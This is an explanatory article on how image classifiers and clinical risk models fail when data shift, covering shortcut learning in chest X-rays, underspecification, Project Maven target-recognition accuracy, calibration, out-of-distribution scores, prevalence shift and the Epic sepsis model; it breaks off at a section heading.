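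AUC is the chance that a system ranks an ill patient above a healthy one. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH data had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The network's AUC within each of the original hospitals was lower than the pooled figure, so the drop at the new hospital doesn't show that it lost skill there. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's test X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The pooled figure is higher because roughly three-quarters of the comparisons behind it match a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't, and knowing the hospital is enough to rank those two correctly. When the researchers ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays, the AUC was 0.861.

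To test this explanation, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% in each set. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, pooled test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
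| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did in the pooled test. At Indiana, all four networks trained on unequal data did worse than the one trained on equal data. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are uncertain by nearly 0.1 in either direction, but the pooled results alone are good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue.

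A separate network, which the team trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but covering the tokens would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of these were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, possibly because of differences in image processing or compression.

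Building a system for a single hospital may not avoid the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could always tell whether a portable X-ray was taken on the wards or in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of images was stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

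### X-rays for COVID-19

The pandemic led to a more extreme case. Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available at first, so developers often took positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, journal version 2021). The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from various websites, while the 112,120 negative images were the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used.

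When all the sick patients in a dataset come from one source and all the healthy ones from another, any consistent difference between the sources separates the two groups perfectly. For example, if Hospital A had only pneumonia patients and Hospital B had none, a mark identifying the hospital would be enough for 100% accuracy. Janizek explained in a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School that a system can then "just learn to recognize datasets" and ignore the disease.

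The networks did well on held-back images from this dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on a second one, from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers had expected the Spanish data to be less prone to shortcuts, since the positive and negative images came from the same region and the same research team had published both. But networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on held-back images from that dataset and badly on the other one. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from a wider range of hospitals in a different period, and the networks could apparently use the resulting differences to tell the two groups apart.

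DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. The labels might also have meant different things in the two datasets, a problem called concept shift. X-rays chosen for a scientific paper probably show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

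The researchers then looked for the cues behind the predictions. Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, sometimes picked out the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. To test whether the markers affected the output, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose with a marker typical of the positive images and fell with one typical of the negative images. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the patient's collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the two sources had been positioned differently.

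The researchers concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is a reasonable inference, but they didn't measure it directly. Half of the performance disappeared in the new data. The remaining half could also have come partly from shortcuts, because the researchers showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. They didn't establish how much the COVID-19 networks relied on these cues.

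Better data collection can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) trained programs to detect particular kinds of shortcut and ran them on four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. In COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, sharpness and contrast helped to separate positive from negative images. The programs found no such cues in the other three, which medical professionals had curated, though those collections could still contain other cues.

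### Equal scores, different systems

According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave's team created and audited hundreds of models because randomness in training can lead the same instructions to produce many different ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many systems that do equally well on held-back data from the same source. These systems may behave very differently elsewhere.

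The simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days D for which they remain infectious. Infections initially grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate this difference but not β or D separately. If infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day, β = 0.3 and D = 5 fit the counts just as well as β = 0.15 and D = 20. But the first pair of values predicts that about 6% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 30%. More precise counts from the first few weeks could not settle which forecast is right.

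A neural network has far more unknowns. The one that Zech and colleagues used had almost 7 million adjustable values. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network for diabetic retinopathy that differed only in the random values at the start of the last stage of training. The copies' AUCs were similar on the standard test set of 3,712 images but varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The smaller sample didn't seem to explain this (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had almost identical calibration (how well their stated confidence matched the results) on four familiar types of camera, but clearly different calibration on the new one.

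Ten copies and 287 images are a small sample, but the team found the same pattern in a larger experiment with everyday photographs. Fifty copies of one network averaged 75.9% accuracy on the original photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the original photographs poorly predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

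Underspecification differs from the shortcut in the two-hospital example, where the mark gave higher accuracy than the shadow, so training would push every copy of the system towards the mark. D'Amour and colleagues mention a real case in which a network for skin cancer relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink may have reflected things the doctors knew that the picture did not show, in which case a system had to use it to get the best possible score.

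Now suppose that the shadow is as reliable as the mark, appearing in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. When the two cues disagree, pneumonia is as likely as not, so no rule can do better than 90%. A system that follows the mark and a system that follows the shadow both score 90% on the pooled test, so the test can't distinguish them. At Hospital C, the mark system would get 50% and the shadow system 90%. Which one the developer ends up with may depend on the random starting values.

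Training several copies of a model can help diagnose a failure. If all of them do badly at a new hospital in the same way, the problem is probably in the training data, and the developer needs better data. If some do well, the developer can choose one of those without losing accuracy on the original test. Flawed data and differences between copies can also occur together. D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of a language model with nearly equal test scores differed greatly in how strongly they linked occupations with gender.

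More pretraining seems to help only partly. The pneumonia and COVID-19 networks were both pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs before being trained on X-rays, and they still learned shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection. It got 55.5% of the pixelated photographs right, compared with 19.7% for the smaller network, but accuracy still varied several times as much between its copies on these photographs as on normal ones. Those networks date from 2020 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about today's large pretrained medical models.

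### When a drop has another cause

A system can also do worse at a new hospital without having used a shortcut. In the December 2025 study by Gordaliza and colleagues, imaging was the main cause of the brain-scan software's losses when the centre changed, and annotation was the main cause when the annotator changed. A second measure, the F1 score, ranked the two causes in the same order as the overlap score. The researchers attributed 14.2 points of change to imaging and 8.4 to annotation at a new centre, compared with 5.8 to imaging and 12.8 to annotation with a new annotator. The spread was again about as large as the estimates, and for individual pairs of annotators the change in the overlap score ranged from almost nothing to 52.6 points.

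To get these estimates, the team trained classifiers to tell the original cases from the new ones, separately for images and annotations. They used the classifiers' output to give more weight to original cases that resembled the new ones in either their images or their annotations. The software's score on the reweighted cases estimates how it would do if only the images, or only the annotations, had changed.

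This method works only if some of the original cases resemble the new ones. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital almost without error, and when hospitals are that easy to tell apart, very few cases would be similar enough to reweight. Researchers also need to know in advance how patients, scanners and annotators affect the data. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest checking the method on synthetic data, where the true causes are known, but leave that for future work.

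### How to find a shortcut

Testing a system on data from another hospital exposes a shortcut if the cue is missing there or has a different meaning, but not if both hospitals share the cue. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. In the NIH collection, many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show the tube. A network that looked for tubes might do well at any hospital that treats the condition this way, but it could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they don't have a tube yet. Results from another hospital can also underestimate a system's performance if the specialists there label images differently, or be too imprecise to be of much use, as with Indiana's 39 cases.

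Altering an image, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, can expose a cue even if every hospital shares it, but someone has to think of the cue first. Editing can also make the picture unnatural, and that alone can change the output, which is why the comparison with random patches was important. Heat maps can suggest what to alter, but they show where a network is sensitive, which helps less when a cue such as contrast is spread over the whole image. Developers can also look for suspicious patterns before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) offers free software that checks large collections and selects images for people to review. It also warns that adding more data doesn't necessarily prevent shortcuts.

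Scoring subgroups separately is often the easiest check because it needs no new images. In the two-hospital example, the mark system calls every patient at Hospital A ill and every patient at Hospital B healthy, so its AUC within each hospital is 0.5. Zech and colleagues' separate scores for Mount Sinai and NIH exposed much of the problem without any data from Indiana. But developers can compare only groups they have recorded, and nobody had thought to separate Mount Sinai's two types of scanner. Some groups are also too small to give a reliable result. D'Amour and colleagues had only 109 test images for one of the darker skin types in their dermatology data. In the COVID-19 dataset that DeGrave and colleagues recreated, separate scores for each source would not have helped, because neither source had both positive and negative images.

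## Target recognition from new angles, terrain and weather

A detector that has learned no shortcuts can still fail, because a vehicle looks very different from another angle, on other terrain or in other weather, even without camouflage. Armed forces face these changes whenever they move to a new region, and they often have few pictures from there to train on.

### From pixels to a label

Automatic target recognition software processes an image as a grid of numbers. In an ordinary photograph, the numbers give the brightness of each colour; in an infrared image, the heat each spot gives off; and in a radar image, the strength of the echo. The software picks out areas that may contain an object, and a neural network passes each area through layers of filters. Early layers respond to edges and corners, and later ones to combinations of these, such as a row of wheels. The last layer produces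 a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "tank", "missile launcher" and "truck", and a formula converts the scores into percentages. The software labels the object with the highest-scoring class and reports that class's percentage as its confidence.

If the confidence is high enough, a box appears around the object on the operator's screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes yellow boxes around potential targets in live drone and satellite video. The software may repeat this process for every frame. In an interview for *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about the programme, described early software in Somalia whose detections flickered on and off because it found an object in some frames and missed it in others. If a system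 finds a truck in 80% of the frames in a 30-frame-per-second video, the box is missing from six frames every second.

The camera angle determines which parts of a vehicle an image shows. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a missile launcher 12 metres long, 3 metres wide and 3 metres high would fill 40 × 10 = 400 pixels from directly above, all of them showing its top. From the side, with the camera 30 degrees above the horizon, the top would shrink to 200 pixels and the side of the vehicle would add about 350. Nearly two-thirds of the vehicle's pixels would then show wheels, doors and other parts that are invisible from above.

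The background can change the picture just as much. Suppose the launcher has a brightness of 120 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), while desert sand has 180 and forest 60. The launcher is then darker than the sand but brighter than the forest, so a filter that responds only to dark shapes on light ground would miss it in the forest. Snow can cover part of the vehicle as well as the ground. In infrared, a vehicle that stands out at night may almost disappear once the sun has warmed the ground to the vehicle's temperature.

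These are all covariate shifts, since they change how a launcher looks in an image but not its correct label. Damage is a mixed case. A tank that has lost its turret is still a tank, but it is no longer much of a threat, so a damage-assessment system has to label it differently. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms in Ukraine couldn't make this distinction and were therefore no use for checking whether a strike had worked.

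### Few pictures, mostly of one kind

A network can learn to cope with different angles and backgrounds if its training pictures include them. But ten types of vehicle, eight directions, three camera heights, five kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and three sensors make 10,800 combinations. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, says that training a single algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, which is less than one per combination. A network can often generalise from similar combinations, so it doesn't need to train on every one, but it needs more variety than military archives tend to offer.

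*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 article in Defense One, explains that an air force may have a great deal of overhead drone or satellite imagery but very little from other angles, because those views weren't useful on the battlefield. Getting pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles from every side is also much harder than filming more pedestrians, as driverless car companies can do.

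Even data the military has already collected may be unusable or erased. When the Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, the team had access to several years of footage, but Manson told The Wire China that it was sitting in cupboards and wouldn't work with current systems. Later, when the team wanted to detect submarines, it found that the Navy wiped the hard drives on its submarine-hunting planes after every mission. Labelling was also a problem. The first labellers were volunteers from the armed forces. Their work was inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms did better in some cases. The agency that oversees part of Maven now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

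Lopsided data can also hide the weakness they cause. If 95% of the test pictures show desert, and a system is right on 70% of those and 30% of the rest, its overall score is 68%, only two points below its desert score.

Developers increasingly fill the gaps with synthetic images, generated by computer from real data. A program can use a three-dimensional model of a launcher to produce thousands of pictures from any angle and in any season. Nobody has to label these pictures by hand, because the program placed the launcher in the scene. Synthetic images should work best for missing angles, since the program can calculate perspective from the vehicle's shape.

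Synthetic data works less well for things the developer doesn't know, such as what the back of a new enemy vehicle looks like, where mud collects on it or how a particular sensor distorts the picture. It can also teach the network a shortcut. If every launcher in the training data is synthetic and every empty field is real, the network can learn to recognise computer graphics, much as the COVID-19 networks learned to recognise where an X-ray came from. Testing on more synthetic images would not reveal this, so developers still need to test on some real pictures. The Defense One article notes the growing use of synthetic data but gives no results for it.

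### What Maven scored

Several accuracy figures for Maven have become public, all through journalists. They are for its recognition algorithms. CSIS distinguishes these from Maven Smart System, the platform that displays the algorithms' detections alongside other intelligence.

According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which also describes the Bloomberg report, adds that the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data was skewed towards deserts.

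The other figures come from Manson's 2026 book, *Project Maven*, and her interviews about it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) cites the book's figure for the early deployment in Somalia, and *Point, click, destroy* gives the figures for Afghanistan and the Philippines.

| Place or condition | Date | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia | From late 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
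| Afghanistan | Not given | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | Not given | 30% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 2022 | Detection scores of 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
| Tests, overall | Published 2024 | 60% (analysts 84%) | Air Force Times |
| Tests, bad weather or poor visibility | Published 2024 | Under 30% | Air Force Times |

These numbers don't all measure the same thing. The Somali figure is about positive predictive value, the share of detections that are real. The 60% could be the share of objects that Maven found, or the share of found objects that it labelled correctly. Neither account of the Bloomberg report gives the number of test images or explains what counted as correct. They also give no figure for analysts in bad weather, when people see less too, so the 84% isn't a fair comparison for the "under 30%". Manson told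 The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to measure accuracy partly because it had no human baseline, but she may have been describing a time before the test that produced the 84%.

The drop from Afghanistan to the Philippines is better evidence that location matters, because both results apparently come from the same models. The review attributes the drop to the change in background from dusty yellow ground to thick green jungle. But Manson said in the interview that the objects also differed, so the background may not explain the whole drop.

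In Ukraine, the algorithms failed on snow and on tanks. The team collected more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how the team pressed Microsoft and Amazon to retrain their algorithms overnight. Detection scores recovered, though Manson gives no figure for how far. Russia invaded in February 2022, and Kraus reports that by May the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly passing possible targets to the Ukrainians. That suggests a useful recovery within about three months, but the number of targets passed on doesn't show how many were real. The recovery was also selective, since the team ended up with only about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for use in Ukraine.

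Preparation has helped only partly. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and in 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But sea spray could interrupt tracking on drone boats with a single camera, and Manson said in 2026 that accuracy at sea was still "not where anyone would want it to be". She also reports that target recognition on board drones has not succeeded, though partly for reasons unrelated to vision, such as late deliveries and contractors who preferred their own software.

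Maven has also outperformed people at times. In Somalia, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of a planned strike. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it found him in less than a second. Such anecdotes can't establish how well the software performs on average.

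Better figures may be slow to become public. Maven's budget is secret, and the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years. CSIS's explainer drew on unpublished documents from Palantir, the company that built Maven Smart System, but it has no accuracy figure for target recognition. Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, that Maven's first chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in active wars, arguing that this was the only way to improve them.

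### A test in which confidence stayed high

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time on the new data, though its confidence was 90%. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

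This is an official's account, and *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* cites no published study of the test. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell how much the angle alone contributed. The article says that the program did well under perfect conditions but doesn't give its score for them or the number of classes it could choose from. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time with four equally common classes and 5% of the time with 20. Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson described an experiment with data from a second sensor.

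A system's stated confidence matters because an operator may use it to decide which detections to check. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, nine in ten detections made with 90% confidence should be correct.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. A tester sorts n answers into k groups by stated confidence. Group 1 has n₁ answers, an average confidence of c₁ and a share a₁ of right answers, and so on for the other groups:

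ECE = (n₁/n) × |a₁ − c₁| + … + (nₖ/n) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers.

| Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.053, so confidence is off by about five percentage points on average. If Simpson's 90% was the average confidence, the ECE in his test was at least 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. Splitting the answers into groups could raise this figure but not lower it, because overconfidence in one group doesn't cancel underconfidence in another.

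A system can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. A program that always stated a confidence of 25% and was right 25% of the time would have an ECE of zero. It would be poor at finding missiles, but the operator would know from its stated confidence not to rely on it. Calibration, like accuracy, depends on the data, as D'Amour and colleagues found when they tested retinal networks on images from a new type of camera.

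### Why an unfamiliar image can get a confident label

The formula that converts scores into percentages, called softmax, helps explain how confidence can stay high. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, give it in this form, where zⱼ is the score for class j and there are k classes:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)]

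The percentages always add up to 100, so the network must divide all its confidence among the classes on its list, even if the object belongs to none of them. The percentages also depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose a clear picture of a tank gets 8 points for "tank", 5 for "launcher" and 4 for "truck". Softmax turns this into 94% for "tank". A combine harvester that hardly resembles any of the three might get 1, −2 and −3. The differences are the same, so softmax also gives the harvester 94% for "tank".

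A network can be more confident about strange objects than familiar ones. Suppose a network separates launchers from trucks by length alone, giving "truck" 0 points and "launcher" one point for every metre over eight. It would label a 12-metre vehicle a launcher with 98% confidence, and a 20-metre barn a launcher with more than 99.99% confidence, because the barn is further from the eight-metre dividing line. Real networks use many features at once, but an unusual image can similarly end up far from the dividing line.

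In Simpson's test, the missiles were presumably among the classes the network could choose, but from above their pixels may have resembled another class more closely. Developers could add a class for "none of these", but the network would learn it from examples, and a new kind of object or view might not resemble those examples either.

Another option is to look for unfamiliar images before trusting the label. Some methods use the size of the raw scores, which softmax discards. One of these, the energy score, is in its simplest form the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula:

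energy = ln[exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)]

The energy is 8.1 for the clear picture of the tank and 1.1 for the harvester, so a threshold of 4 would accept the tank and reject the harvester. Li and colleagues note that energy and similar scores have worked better than the highest percentage for detecting anomalies and failures. But the barn would pass this check too, because its energy is 12, compared with only 4 for the 12-metre launcher.

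A check of this kind is another rejection threshold and, like the one in Google's retinal system, it reduces the number of images the software classifies. During an army's first winter in a new region, nearly every picture would be unfamiliar. The software might correctly reject almost all of them, which would alert the operators to a problem, but they would still have to find the tanks themselves.

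### Estimating accuracy without labels

An army in a new region will have plenty of pictures before anyone has labelled them. Li and colleagues' tool, MOVAL, tries to estimate a network's accuracy on such pictures from its outputs alone. The simplest estimate is the network's average confidence. If Simpson's 90% was an average, that estimate would have put the program's accuracy at 90%.

MOVAL therefore first corrects the confidence, using labelled images from the original source. It can divide every score by a number T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the tank's 94% becomes 74%. It can also use a confidence threshold. If the network was right on 80% of the original images, the threshold is set at the confidence that 80% of its answers on those images exceeded. If only 60% of its answers exceed the threshold in a new place, the estimated accuracy there is 60%. Existing methods apply one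 correction to all classes, but Li and colleagues fit a separate one for each class because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones.

They tested this on image classification with 197 kinds of shift. The average error in the estimated accuracy fell from 4.5 percentage points to 2.9 for a method that combines both corrections. That is close enough to be useful. But only seven of the shifts were real, all collections of skin photographs from other institutions, and the other 190 were artificial distortions of everyday pictures.

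The estimates were also much worse for the measures an operator might care about most. With separate corrections, the error averaged 5.8 points for accuracy across the methods tested, but 15 points for sensitivity and 27 points for positive predictive value. In a harder test, the new images came only from the two rarest of ten classes, a situation an army looking for a rare type of launcher could face. Separate corrections reduced the error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, so the estimate was still very rough.

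No method that uses only the outputs can detect every failure. After a concept shift, such as the one caused by captured tanks, the pictures and the network's outputs stay the same, so the estimate does too. The tool also can't fit a correction for a class missing from its labelled images.

Instead of estimating the error rate, a developer can choose an acceptable rate and set a threshold to meet it. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, did this for medical summaries by a language model. A second model scored how well the source supported each sentence, and the software flagged sentences with low scores for a clinician to check. The aim was that at most 15% of summaries would contain an unsupported sentence without a flag. Given n labelled documents, of which a share R break this rule at some threshold, the threshold is acceptable if

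[n/(n + 1)] × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.15

With 350 documents, up to 51 may break the rule. On new documents from the same five collections, average failure rates were between 5.7% and 12.8%, within the limit.

The guarantee holds only if the new documents come from the same population as the labelled ones. When the team used thresholds on another type of document, or on documents of a different length, without resetting them, they controlled errors less reliably. Bedi and colleagues say each new setting needs fresh calibration on local examples. The measured miss rate can also depend on who labels the examples. A similar threshold, for important facts missing from a summary, was also meant to keep misses to 15%. On 15 doctor–patient conversations, the rate was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by another's.

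Recalibration can restore the error rate without restoring efficiency. On two of the collections, the best scoring model met the target error rate by flagging about 14% of sentences, while a much smaller model had to flag all of them. Similarly, a target detector whose scores were nearly uninformative in snow would have to send nearly every picture to an analyst to keep its promised error rate.

A few labelled pictures from the new setting can expose a gross failure much more directly. A system that is right 90% of the time has about a 0.2% chance of getting five or fewer out of ten pictures right, while one that is right 25% of the time has a 98% chance. Ten labelled pictures from the second sensor would almost certainly have revealed the problem in Simpson's test, provided they came from separate occasions, since ten frames of the same missile provide little more information than one. Ten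 pictures are too few to reliably distinguish a system that is right 25% of the time from one that is right 40% of the time.

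## Rare cases and false alarms

A detector can recognise its targets as well in the field as it did in the test and still raise mostly false alarms, because the targets are much rarer there. This problem, called prevalence shift, can occur even when the pictures are clear, the terrain is familiar and the model has learned no shortcuts. Anyone who knows a system's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the effect in advance.

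### From sensitivity to predictive value

Write Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and π for prevalence, the share of people who have the disease. A share Se × π of everyone screened is ill and gets a flag. A share (1 − Sp) × (1 − π) is healthy and gets a flag anyway. Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (Se × π) / [Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)]

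Bayes' rule turns the chance of a flag given the disease into the chance of the disease given a flag. For severe or proliferative retinopathy in India, Brant and colleagues found that Google's system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%, and that 3.7% of patients had the disease. The formula gives 0.0359 / (0.0359 + 0.0347), or about 51%, and they observed 50.7%. The system was slightly less accurate for the broader category of sight-threatening disease, but 67.9% of its flags were right because the condition was more common, affecting 10.1% of patients.

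The match only confirms the arithmetic, since all these figures come from the same patients. The formula is more useful for predicting results elsewhere. The table keeps the sensitivity and specificity for severe disease fixed and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Positive predictive value | False alarms per case found |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92% | 0.09 |
| 3.7% | 51% | 1 |
| 0.5% | 12% | 7 |
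| 0.01% | 0.3% | 371 |

The rule is simpler in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × Se / (1 − Sp)

A flag multiplies the odds of disease by a number called the likelihood ratio, which measures how informative the flag is. For the retinal system, this ratio is 0.97 / 0.036, or about 27. At a prevalence of 3.7%, the odds of severe disease are about 1 to 26 before a flag and roughly even after it.

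### A hundred launchers

Suppose an army surveys a region with 100,000 objects, of which 100 are missile launchers. Its detector finds 90% of the launchers and mistakes 1% of the other objects for launchers. The result is 90 correct detections and 999 false alarms. Only about 8% of the detections are correct, so analysts have to check about 12 detections for each launcher they find.

On a test set of 1,000 pictures of launchers and 1,000 of other vehicles, the same detector makes 900 correct detections and 10 false ones, for a predictive value of 99%.

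Developers build test sets like this, which statisticians call enriched, because a random sample of 2,000 objects from the region would contain about two launchers, far too few to estimate sensitivity. Enrichment doesn't distort sensitivity or specificity as long as the chosen pictures are typical of their kind. But accuracy and predictive value from an enriched set are poor guides to performance in the field unless someone recalculates them for the real prevalence.

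An enriched set also has too few non-targets to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. Finding every launcher would raise the detector's predictive value in the region only from 8% to 9%. For half of its detections to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%, or about one false alarm in the 1,000 test pictures of other vehicles. Even a detector with no false alarms in those pictures could plausibly have an actual false-alarm rate of 0.3%, which would produce 300 false alarms in the region.

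A second check can help more than a better detector. Suppose an analyst looks at all 1,089 detections and confirms 90% of the launchers and 5% of the false alarms. This leaves 81 launchers and 50 false alarms, so 62% of the confirmed detections are real. The calculation assumes that the analyst's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If the same odd shadow fools both, the second check helps much less.

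### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, is a leading cause of death in hospitals, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, built a model that uses a patient's record to score the risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the first version on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019.

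Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospital stays, or 7%. Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own material, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. When set to alert at any score of 6 or more, the model gave alerts in 6,971 stays. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Sepsis occurred in 12% of the stays with alerts, which is the model's positive predictive value.

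Rarity explains only part of this. The counts imply a specificity of 83% and a likelihood ratio of about 2, so an alert only about doubled the odds of sepsis. A system with the retinal software's ratio of 27 would have had a predictive value of about 66% at the same prevalence. Many of the 843 patients were also already getting treatment. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 alerts.

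Part of the gap between Michigan's AUC and Epic's comes from the labels, because Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis is imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

Epic objected to the threshold. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes its reply that a score of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher threshold would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. That is true, but the model already missed two-thirds of the cases at the low threshold. Raising it can't reduce that share or change the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

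Even 0.63 may overstate how well the model performs. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They scored the model on all its predictions, then only on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and then only on those made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Such orders suggest that the clinicians suspected sepsis.

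| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before signs of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the predictive value is about the same as the prevalence, so an alert gave clinicians almost no new information. The model's predictions seem to have partly reflected what clinicians already suspected, much as the skin-cancer network relied on ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Earlier predictions also use less data, which could explain some of the drop, and the researchers examined this separately. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model under different workflows and reported benefits for patients.

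Frequent false alarms can also lead staff to ignore a system. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

### The revised model and its rivals

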